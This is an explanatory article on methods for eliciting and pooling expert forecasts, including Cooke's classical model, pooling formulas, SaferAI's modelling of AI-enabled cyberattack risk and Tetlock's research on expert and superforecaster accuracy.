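The seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs reported in 1988 that performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance on professional ones. Experienced and inexperienced people did about equally well outside their field, but the experienced ones did much better within it.

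For each quantity, an expert typically gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. With 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should find about one true value below her range, nine in the lower part, nine in the upper part and one above. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from this pattern at least as much by chance. (This is not the Brier score, and here higher is better.)

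Calibration alone would reward very wide ranges, so the model also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. It multiplies the two scores, sets the weight of anyone below a calibration cut-off to zero, and divides the remaining weight in proportion to the products. In this invented example, the cut-off is 0.05:

| Expert | True values below range / lower part / upper part / above range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
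|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 / 8 / 8 / 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 61% |
| Ben | 3 / 7 / 8 / 2 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 39% |
| Cleo | 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0.0003 | 0% |

Cleo gives the narrowest ranges, but half the true values fall outside them. Her high information score can't make up for her poor calibration, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands while information scores differ much less.

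Real experts are often like Cleo. Across 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts (71%) had calibration scores below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. The experts may not know who that is. In the few studies that asked experts to rate one another, the group's rankings were negatively correlated with performance. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them worked about as well as weighting them equally.

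Performance weights produced the best combined score for calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies, equal weights in three, and averaging the experts' ranges in four. However, the analysts had used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which gave performance weights an advantage.

Cooke's supporters responded by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the others. Performance weights still beat equal weights overall, though their calibration was worse than before. Researchers disagree about how to divide the questions. Luck has a large effect on who gets the most weight if too few are used to set the weights, but leaving too few for the test makes it impossible to tell a good method from a bad one. A common compromise is to use about 80% to set the weights.

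Even a perfect test of this kind would cover only seed questions. The quantities the study is about seldom become known while it is running, and skill at predicting next month's data breaches may not carry over to predicting an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Practitioners of the classical model also produced nearly all the evidence for it, partly because few other people test their experts.

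The evidence favours performance weights when organisers have plenty of relevant seed questions, but such questions are rarely available for AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, for example, reports no objectively verifiable data linking a benchmark score to the help an attacker would get. Organisers could still ask how many victims ransomware gangs will name next quarter, or how the next AI model will score on a benchmark. A dozen such questions might not separate good experts from very good ones, but they could identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow.

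### Three ways to pool five forecasts

Organisers who give everyone equal weight still have to choose a formula for combining the forecasts. Suppose five experts put the chance of an attack next year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 11.6% and the median, the middle forecast, is 5%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 5.7%. It converts each probability to odds (1% becomes 1 to 99, or about 0.0101), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

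The three formulas respond differently when one expert gives a more extreme answer:

| Formula | Original five | If the 40% were 90% | If the 1% were 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.6% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% | 9.2% | 2.3% |

The mean is defensible when the experts hold different theories and nobody can tell which is right. If each theory has a one-in-five chance of being true, the chance of an attack is exactly the mean. The mean also suits decisions about money. If the attack would cost $10 million, the expected loss is $1.16 million using the mean and $500,000 using the median. Using the median would almost ignore the possibility that the expert who said 40% knows something the others don't.

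The median is safer than the mean when some answers may be mistakes or attempts to influence the result. On the easiest task in SaferAI's pilot, one expert's initial estimate of 75% pulled the mean up to 35%. After that expert's revision and some smaller ones, the mean fell to 28%. The median was 28% both times.

But the median can be erratic when a panel is split into two camps. On the second-hardest task, the final answers were 33%, 33%, 55%, 60% and 60%. If one more expert had answered 33%, the median would have dropped from 55% to 44%, while the mean would have moved only from 48% to 46%. Neither 44% nor 46% matches any expert's answer, so readers need to see the split.

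The geometric mean of odds works well when forecasters have thought carefully about the difference between small probabilities such as 1% and 0.1%. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds, so the experts get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. With the mean, updating first gives 18.2% and pooling first gives 20.8%. But with the geometric mean of odds, one person who carelessly writes 0.01% can more than halve the result, and one who writes zero makes it zero.

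Organisers should choose the formula before they see the answers. Otherwise, someone could pick the formula that gives the number they want, such as the median of these five forecasts for a reassuring number or the mean for an alarming one. Organisers should also publish every forecast so that readers can try the other formulas.

Pooling ranges raises a similar problem. If one expert is sure that a value lies between 10 and 20, and another that it lies between 60 and 70, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 35 to 45, which both experts consider wrong. In 18 of the 33 studies above, averaged ranges failed a standard test of calibration. A mixture instead gives half the probability to each expert's view, so the pooled estimate is wider but reflects their views more accurately.

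### Why a large panel may know little more than a small one

Pooling works because individual errors partly cancel out. They cancel much less when people read the same papers, trust the same benchmarks or work for similar employers, because then they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Let n be the number of experts and ρ (the Greek letter rho) the average correlation between their errors. If their errors are equally large on average, the mean of their estimates is about as reliable as the mean of this many independent experts:

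> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the variance of a mean. If n judgements have independent errors of variance σ², their mean has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as dividing n by that amount.

| Assumed ρ | Effective number for 9 experts | Effective number for 272 experts |
|---|---|---|
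| 0 | 9 | 272 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 18.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.2, a panel of 272 is about as informative as five independent experts, and no panel could be more informative than that. The 0.2 is an assumption. To estimate ρ, researchers would need the same people's forecasts on many questions that have since resolved, and AI safety has few of those. But even a modest correlation makes a large panel much less informative than the same number of independent experts.

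This is the best statistical argument for consulting several stakeholder groups. Suppose organisers replace 136 of the 272 experts with people from another group, and the correlation is still 0.2 within each group but zero between them. The effective number of experts rises from about five to almost ten, whereas adding another hundred developers would add almost nothing. A correlation of zero between groups is optimistic, since developers and security practitioners read some of the same news, but any correlation below 0.2 still raises the effective number.

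A large sample is still useful for measuring opinion. The AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers can show fairly precisely what its respondents believe. The effective number instead concerns how far their average can be trusted as a forecast.

### From an attack scenario to a risk estimate

SaferAI's main study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combines most of these methods. It describes nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from invoice redirection by amateurs to the theft of weapon designs by state spies. The researchers elicited human estimates of AI's effect for one of them, in which a gang of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals and encrypts the company's files, and demands roughly $100,000.

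The model calculates yearly damage by multiplying the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An attacker has to complete every step for an attempt to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. The researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics such as getting in, moving between machines and sending out stolen data.

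Because the model multiplies its factors, modest changes in each can produce a large change in the total. For example, 200 gangs that each make ten attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the yearly damage rises to about $253 million, roughly five times as much. Errors multiply in the same way, so a panel that overestimates every factor by half would report the same fivefold increase even if none of the factors had changed.

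The researchers next set a baseline, the level of risk without useful AI. They used past cases and statistics, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and asked a specialist to review each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer. He also started from a finished model, which SaferAI acknowledges may draw reviewers towards the model's numbers.

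To estimate the effect of AI, the experts again imagined a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain level of difficulty. Some questions used Cybench and others used BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. This approach assumes that an AI able to solve a hard task can also solve all the easier ones. The best BountyBench result available to the researchers contradicts this assumption. An OpenAI coding agent had found five of 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, but missed dozens of easier ones. The researchers added up those ranks and treated the agent as if it had solved the first 14 tasks. They call the procedure imperfect, and the error affects every estimate based on it.

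SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In the discussion, some pointed out that AI can't remove every obstacle to joining the ransomware business. The ransomware group LockBit, for instance, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they know the gang's name. Others expected newcomers to manage without such a partnership by using old ransomware code that anyone can download, and a benchmark can't settle this kind of disagreement.

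A computer then combined the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each factor from that expert's curves, calculating the damage, and repeating the process many times. The result was a mixture of the experts' views, with each expert given equal weight. Because each calculation used only one expert's answers, it didn't combine one person's view of the number of gangs with another's view of their success rate.

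The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is reasonable, since nobody has seen criminals use such a system. One expert gave a value only a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI.

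The researchers also tested whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if everyone has the same evidence. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts who disagreed with nearly everyone were therefore no less confident. They may have been right, since the test doesn't measure accuracy.

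The headline figure for total risk, the mean of the experts' pooled estimate, was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes because a minority of very high outcomes pulled it up. The mean is a reasonable choice for expected damage, but here it depends heavily on the few highest estimates.

For the other eight attack scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. Estimated risk was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute the decreases partly to simulated expert answers in which AI tools hindered attackers, and partly to ranges that left out the baseline's high values. The espionage result therefore does not show that AI makes spies less dangerous.

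SaferAI describes its results as illustrations and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Some of the models' simplifications make the risk look too high and others make it look too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The risk looks too high because the models assume that attackers have full access to an AI's abilities, despite any safeguards, and that defenders do not adapt. It looks too low because the models omit entirely new kinds of attack and may underestimate rare disasters.

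The main study can't count as independent confirmation of the pilot because three of the pilot's named participants co-authored the main study, and one of the pilot's authors took part in the main study as an expert. Such overlap is hard to avoid when few people know both AI and cybersecurity, but it is a likely source of correlated errors.

Better evidence must come from outside the panels. Murray and colleagues report that one of their ransomware models predicts many more attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, enough for companies that track attacks to notice. If no increase appears, something in the model is wrong, but even a clear increase would not show how much AI contributed, because criminal methods are changing at the same time. Murray and colleagues also propose publishing predictions before experiments in which people attempt parts of an attack with and without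 AI. These experiments would directly test some of the experts' estimates, though they could not reproduce a state espionage campaign.

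## What did Tetlock's studies find about experts and forecasters?

Nobody can score most of the estimates from SaferAI's panel yet, because they concern events that are hypothetical or hard to observe. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided that problem by collecting forecasts about politics and economics for almost twenty years and checking them against what happened. His results are more favorable to experts than people often suggest when they cite them as evidence that experts forecast their own field badly.

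### Expert Political Judgment

Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock asked 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, about topics such as the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock then scored their calibration and their discrimination, which is how well they separated events that happened from events that did not.

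*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives the total as about 29,000 predictions, while a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner, gives it as 82,361. The larger figure probably counts each of the three outcomes separately, since a third of it is about 27,500.

The experts were too sure of themselves. According to the same review, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock calls this overconfidence the book's major finding.

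Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recall in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists in Tetlock's earlier study struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating simple base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Everyone's accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, up to the study's limit of about five years.

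The non-specialists in the first comparison, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes", also had doctorates but were forecasting outside their own area. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ordinary people forecast as well as experts, though readers often think it does. Undergraduates did far worse than either group. So general knowledge and education helped a great deal, and specialising in the topic added little.

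### Were the experts no better than chance?

Tetlock and colleagues reject the popular reading of the study, that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, and say that critics of experts often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives a version of the popular reading in its introduction to a debate led by Gardner and Tetlock, where it says that many experts have difficulty beating a random guess.

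The exaggeration is easy to make because a single score reflects both what people know and how confident they are. A hypothetical expert who picks the right outcome of three 60% of the time knows something, since random guessing would be right 33% of the time. But if she always gives her favourite 90% and splits the rest equally between the other two, her Brier score (averaged over the three outcomes, lower is better) is 0.23. That is worse than the 0.22 earned by giving every outcome one-third. If she had given her favourite 60%, she would have scored 0.19 with the same knowledge.

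Organisers who find an expert like her should try to correct her confidence before they replace her. This requires enough resolved questions to measure her overconfidence.

### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock sorted his experts by style of thinking into hedgehogs and foxes, a distinction he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big theory, while foxes draw on many theories and sources and are readier to doubt any one of them. Foxes forecast better on average, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions within their own speciality. Experts with the biggest media profiles also forecast especially badly.

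A hedgehog about AI security might expect every kind of attack to grow with the computing power used to train models. A fox would also ask what attacks cost, what defenders are buying, and whether criminals already have a cheaper method. If the hedgehog's theory is right, he will forecast that subject more accurately than the foxes, but organisers can't tell in advance which hedgehog has the right theory.

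The finding about media profiles should worry anyone who finds interviewees by reputation or through snowball recruitment.

### The Good Judgment Project

The US intelligence agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), started a four-year forecasting tournament in 2011. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, it selected five groups from universities and industry to compete. Typical questions asked whether a country would leave the European Union by a certain date, or whether Venezuela's head of state would resign. Tens of thousands of people made over a million forecasts on roughly 500 questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

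Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams. The superforecasters became more accurate the following year, whereas people who had ranked highly by luck should have fallen back towards the average. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) also found individual skill surprisingly consistent in more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. Those participants were generalists, but they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge and so not representative of the public.

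Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improves accuracy by roughly 8–12% and selecting superforecasters improves it by roughly 25–40%. A 10% improvement would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18. The effect of teamwork is harder to isolate because the superforecasters worked in elite teams, which may explain some of their advantage. All of these results concern short-range questions, mostly about events within a year.

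The project also gained a lot from how it pooled forecasts. Its best method took people's most recent answers and gave more weight to forecasters with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests. It then extremized the result, moving the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%.

Extremizing, which moves an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%, makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If several forecasters each say 70% for a different good reason, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%. One way to correct this is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. If such events really happen 84% of the time, this improves the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.13 without any new information. If they happen only 70% of the time, because the forecasters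 all relied on the same evidence, extremizing worsens the score from 0.21 to 0.23.

### Did superforecasters beat the experts?

The project's most famous result is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could see classified information. The figure became public in November 2013, when someone leaked it to David Ignatius, a columnist at the *Washington Post*. People later cited an unpublished study by Goldstein and colleagues to support it, but that study used forecasts from August 2013 to May 2014, so Ignatius can't have seen its full results.

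Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, looked for every study that compared forecasters with experts. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), they reported being 99% confident that forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that forecasters beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly little evidence that forecasters beat experts.

Goldstein and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project's best pool with a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the pooled probability. The pool's average daily Brier score was 0.15, which was 35% better than the analysts' market score of 0.23.

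But the two groups' forecasts were also combined differently. The market gave more influence to analysts who were more confident, while the project gave more weight to people with better records and then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Leech and Yagudin, IFP, 2023) puts the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. On a score of 0.23, that accounts for about 0.02 of the original gap of 0.08. Most of the rest plausibly comes from how the forecasts were combined, and nobody knows how the analysts would have done with the project's formula.

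The study had other problems as a test of superforecasters:

- The winning pool drew on thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin first described it as a superforecaster result, then corrected this after a reader objected.
- The average individual forecaster did notably worse than the intelligence community.
- The researchers chose the best pooling method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.
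- The analysts may not have been forecasting their own subjects. As another reader of the review pointed out, a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the rouble.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in that study.

The accuracy of the analysts' ordinary work is also hard to judge. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that the analysts' prediction market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. Because the reports contained few numbers, five other analysts read them and guessed what probabilities the writers intended. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the result. The readers' guesses had Brier scores ranging from 0.145 to 0.362, and their accuracy had a 0.98 correlation with the accuracy of the readers' own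 forecasts. The study may therefore have measured the readers' forecasting skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

The gap between forecasters and experts is smaller in better-matched comparisons. The forecasting company Hypermind used 217 questions about infectious disease to compare experts, experienced forecasters and people who were both. The experienced forecasters beat the average expert by 3%, and experts with forecasting experience did best. These experts had chosen to take part in forecasting, so other experts might do worse. The study that Leech and Yagudin considered the best found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Superforecasters and experts also tied overall on the short-range questions of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

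Insiders sometimes know more than public forecasters. US intelligence warned in early December 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine and later called the risk very high, while users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February 2022. But Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States.

Leech and Yagudin still think the very best forecasters probably have an edge of 10% or more over experts with no forecasting training. They are less sure about machine learning, where they give a 40% chance that technical expertise matters enough to make competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting a better choice than generalists. Their practical argument for using forecasters is that organisers can check their track records. Even if the best expert is better than the best forecaster, organisers who can't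 identify that expert may end up comparing an excellent forecaster with an average expert.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Tetlock also had a small set of much longer-range forecasts, which he and his colleagues could not fully score until 2022. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and forecast secessions and border changes. Fifteen of the 47 participants were specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group in secession and border disputes.

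Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics because they change slowly. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Topic and horizon | Always predict no change | Always predict the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
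| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column is a demanding standard because it uses the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups still beat it on most of the questions.

On nuclear weapons, specialists clearly outperformed non-specialists at 10 and 25 years. In the 25-year forecasts, specialists gave countries that did become nuclear powers an average chance of 72%, compared with 52% from non-specialists. For countries that didn't, the averages were 9% and 13%. When specialists put a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they were not raising more false alarms to make their subject look important.

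Specialists predicted border changes no better than non-specialists at any time horizon. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that building a nuclear bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has comparably firm principles for predicting a secession. Participants had only about a minute per country, but this handicapped both groups, so it can't explain why specialists had an advantage on only one topic.

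The nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India and Pakistan (1998) and North Korea (2006) changed status, and Pakistan's tests followed India's, so there were arguably just two independent episodes. The specialists still did better when Tetlock and colleagues scored only these three countries, or added near misses such as Iran. This makes it less likely that the specialists succeeded merely by dismissing easy cases such as Sweden, but the sample is still very small.

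### Questions ten or more years out

These studies give little direct support for ten-year forecasts about AI. The Good Judgment Project's record covers forecasts roughly a year ahead, and *Expert Political Judgment* mostly covers forecasts up to five years ahead. The 25-year study shows that people can sometimes forecast much further ahead, but its organisers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and few people would consider AI slow-moving.

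Some questions about AI may still resemble the nuclear ones. A country's ability to make the most advanced chips in 2036 depends on factories, machines and skills that take years to build, and specialists can see which countries have them. Questions about how criminals will use AI in 2036, or how voters will react to a disaster, seem more like the border questions. Organisers could reasonably give specialists more weight on the first kind of question than on the second, though no one has tested this for AI.

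Long horizons also require people to add up risk correctly. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is:

> 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% chance every five years therefore becomes 41% over 25 years. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than the formula implies. An interviewer can catch this by asking an expert for the chance over one, five and ten years, then showing them what the one-year answer implies for the other two. If the expert expects the risk to change as AI improves, the formula no longer applies, but they can explain when and why they expect the change.

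Good scores on common events are a weak reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of catastrophes. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and non-specialists put it at 18%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). The two groups' estimates for the next hundred years were almost the same, at 40% for specialists and 42% for non-specialists.

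### Practices for an interview study

Several habits of good forecasters can fit into an interview of about an hour. Suppose an interviewee expects an attack through an AI agent to cost a named company more than $100 million in 2028.

The interviewer can first help her break the question down. She might give a 90% chance that some cyberattack will cost a company that much, a 15% chance that at least one such attack will come through an agent, and a 40% chance that the public will learn both the cost and the cause. Multiplying these gives about 5%. People easily forget the last condition, which here cuts the answer by more than half.

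The probabilities behind a forecast are worth recording as well as the forecast itself. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997. One thinks North Korea has a 90% chance of getting the bomb within ten years if its regime survives, but that the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving. The other reverses the two numbers. Both put the chance that the regime survives and gets the bomb at 18%, so a study that recorded only that figure would report agreement, even though they disagree sharply about both probabilities.

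Next, the interviewee should give the base rate before explaining why agents are dangerous. She should say how many cyberattacks of any kind have cost a named company more than $100 million in recent years, and how many of those used a method that was new at the time. She can then use her own knowledge to adjust the estimate up or down. If she starts with the explanation, it's tempting to pick a number that fits it.

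An expert should give a number even if she dislikes doing so. Friedman's *Value of Precision* describes the objection that explicit probabilities make guesses look more rigorous than they are. The objection has some merit, but "a real possibility" is no better founded than "5%", and no one can score it for accuracy. The scale should also be fine enough to distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones. In the 25-year study, participants could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 65% of their answers were zero. Anyone who believed the probability was 3% had to give the same answer as someone who thought the event impossible. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, lists finer scales among the ways to make forecasts more accurate.

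Good forecasters also revise often, usually by modest amounts. Suppose the interviewee later reads a report that is twice as likely to appear if the attack is coming as if it isn't. Her odds should double, which raises her estimate from 5% to about 10%. She might otherwise jump to 50% after reading a frightening headline. Organisers of interview studies usually speak to each person once, so to record these revisions they would have to send a short follow-up every few months asking for a new number and the reason for any change.

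Finally, the organisers should score the forecasts and send each person her original forecast beside the outcome. Twenty interviewees answering five questions each won't produce a reliable ranking, because luck will explain much of the difference between them, but their answers might still show that the whole group is overconfident. Training helped the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who made many forecasts, and someone who makes only five may gain less from training.

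## Why might insiders misjudge the future of their own field?

An insider works in the field being forecast. Specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study had an advantage in forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders, so working in a field doesn't by itself make someone a good or bad forecaster of it. Critics have proposed several reasons why experience might not help, some with much better evidence than others.

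In other fields, the best-documented error in expert forecasts is overconfidence, and energy experts mostly expected less progress than occurred. People who distrust forecasts from AI companies, by contrast, usually suspect the companies of expecting too much too soon.

### Too sure, even in physics

Physicists publish measurements with error bars, which show how far off each measurement might be. They can calculate the error that comes from random variation, but they have to estimate systematic error, such as that from a badly adjusted instrument that shifts every reading the same way, using their own judgment. An error bar is therefore partly an expert's prediction of where later, better measurements will fall.

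Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared physicists' estimates of physical constants with later measurements and found that the error bars were consistently too small. They counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, which should happen about 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the actual figure at roughly 10% to 40%. For about 25 years early in the twentieth century, the error bars on the recommended speed of light did not include the modern value.

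Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by their combined uncertainty.

| Type of measurement | Pairs more than 2 units apart | Pairs more than 5 units apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
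| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

The last row says most about causes. In those comparisons, several laboratories measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. They can't have been steering towards an answer that somebody wanted, yet their error bars were the worst in the table. (Not knowing the expected answer also deprived them of a way to catch their own mistakes.)

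People find it hard to allow for problems they haven't thought of. During the first five years of LEP, a large particle collider, nobody considered that local trains might affect measurements of a particle's mass, but current leaking from the electric railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe.

Knowing more doesn't seem to cure experts of overconfidence, even when it makes their estimates more accurate. Physics measurements were good and kept improving, but the ranges around them were too narrow, which suggests keeping an insider's best guess and widening her range. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe nearly 400 projections of 1990 energy demand that the US Department of Energy published in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections were generally more accurate, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the errors were just as large relative to the ranges as before.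 A curve fitted to those errors implies that almost half of such projections miss by more than two standard deviations, when only 5% should. That figure assumes that the forecasters meant their ranges to contain the truth 68% of the time, which they never stated.

### Judging from the inside

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He watched them in field tests, interviewed them, and felt sure he could tell how each would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt that he understood each new candidate.

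Insiders may misjudge their field's future because they take the inside view, predicting from the details of the case in front of them. Those details fit together into a story, and people tend to be confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. An AI researcher who knows exactly how a new training method works can tell a very consistent story about what it will lead to, but she may never ask how often methods that looked as good failed.

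Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared people's judgements with the results of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, people did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. In an older experiment, 29 clinicians used personality tests to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic. The researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician, and it was nearly always more accurate than that clinician. Each formula contained only the clinician's own habits, applied the same way to every patient, so the clinicians must have lost accuracy by being inconsistent.

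Formulas are hard to apply to AI because they need many similar cases, a measurable outcome and fairly stable conditions. The clinicians' experiment drew on 861 patients, but there is no comparable record of AI-run attacks on power grids. Forecasters also have to decide which earlier cases count as similar. AI might spread through the economy like electricity or like another kind of office software, and insiders may be the best people to judge which comparison is sound. The inside view does the most harm when people ignore a decent outside view.

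### Energy experts expected too little

The cost of energy technology is one subject with a decent outside view. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, three doublings reduce the cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of its starting level. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Forecasters can use either law without knowing how a solar panel works, though to use Wright's law they must also forecast production.

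In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested models based on both laws against experts on six energy technologies. They made model forecasts using various past years as starting points, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models did better overall. Their ranges captured the actual costs more often, and their middle forecasts were closer. But every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. The experts' ranges for 2030 are generally narrower than the models'.

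Meng and colleagues say the shortfall probably arose because policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. An expert on solar cells doesn't necessarily know what subsidies governments will offer. But the test covers only one period and a set of related technologies, as co-author Laura Diaz Anadon points out in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. If one policy made several technologies cheaper at once, the six underestimates are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be.

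*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser et al., 2021) found that wind experts had lowered their cost forecasts since a survey five years earlier, partly because costs had fallen so much in the meantime. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic. More generally, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis et al., 2021) reports that many expert forecasts of technology have been inaccurate and seriously overconfident.

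The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir gave Quartz a social explanation: an expert who predicts that a cost will drop 80% in ten years risks being laughed at, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. The same article notes that although costs fell faster than experts forecast, people adopted renewable energy more slowly than the costs alone would suggest, because politics and established energy companies slowed it. An AI researcher could likewise underestimate what next year's models will be able to do and overestimate how much people will use them.

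### Research skill without forecasting practice

Someone can be excellent at explaining a subject and have no practice at predicting it. A researcher who studies why political polarisation rises, for example, may never have had to estimate how high it will be next March.

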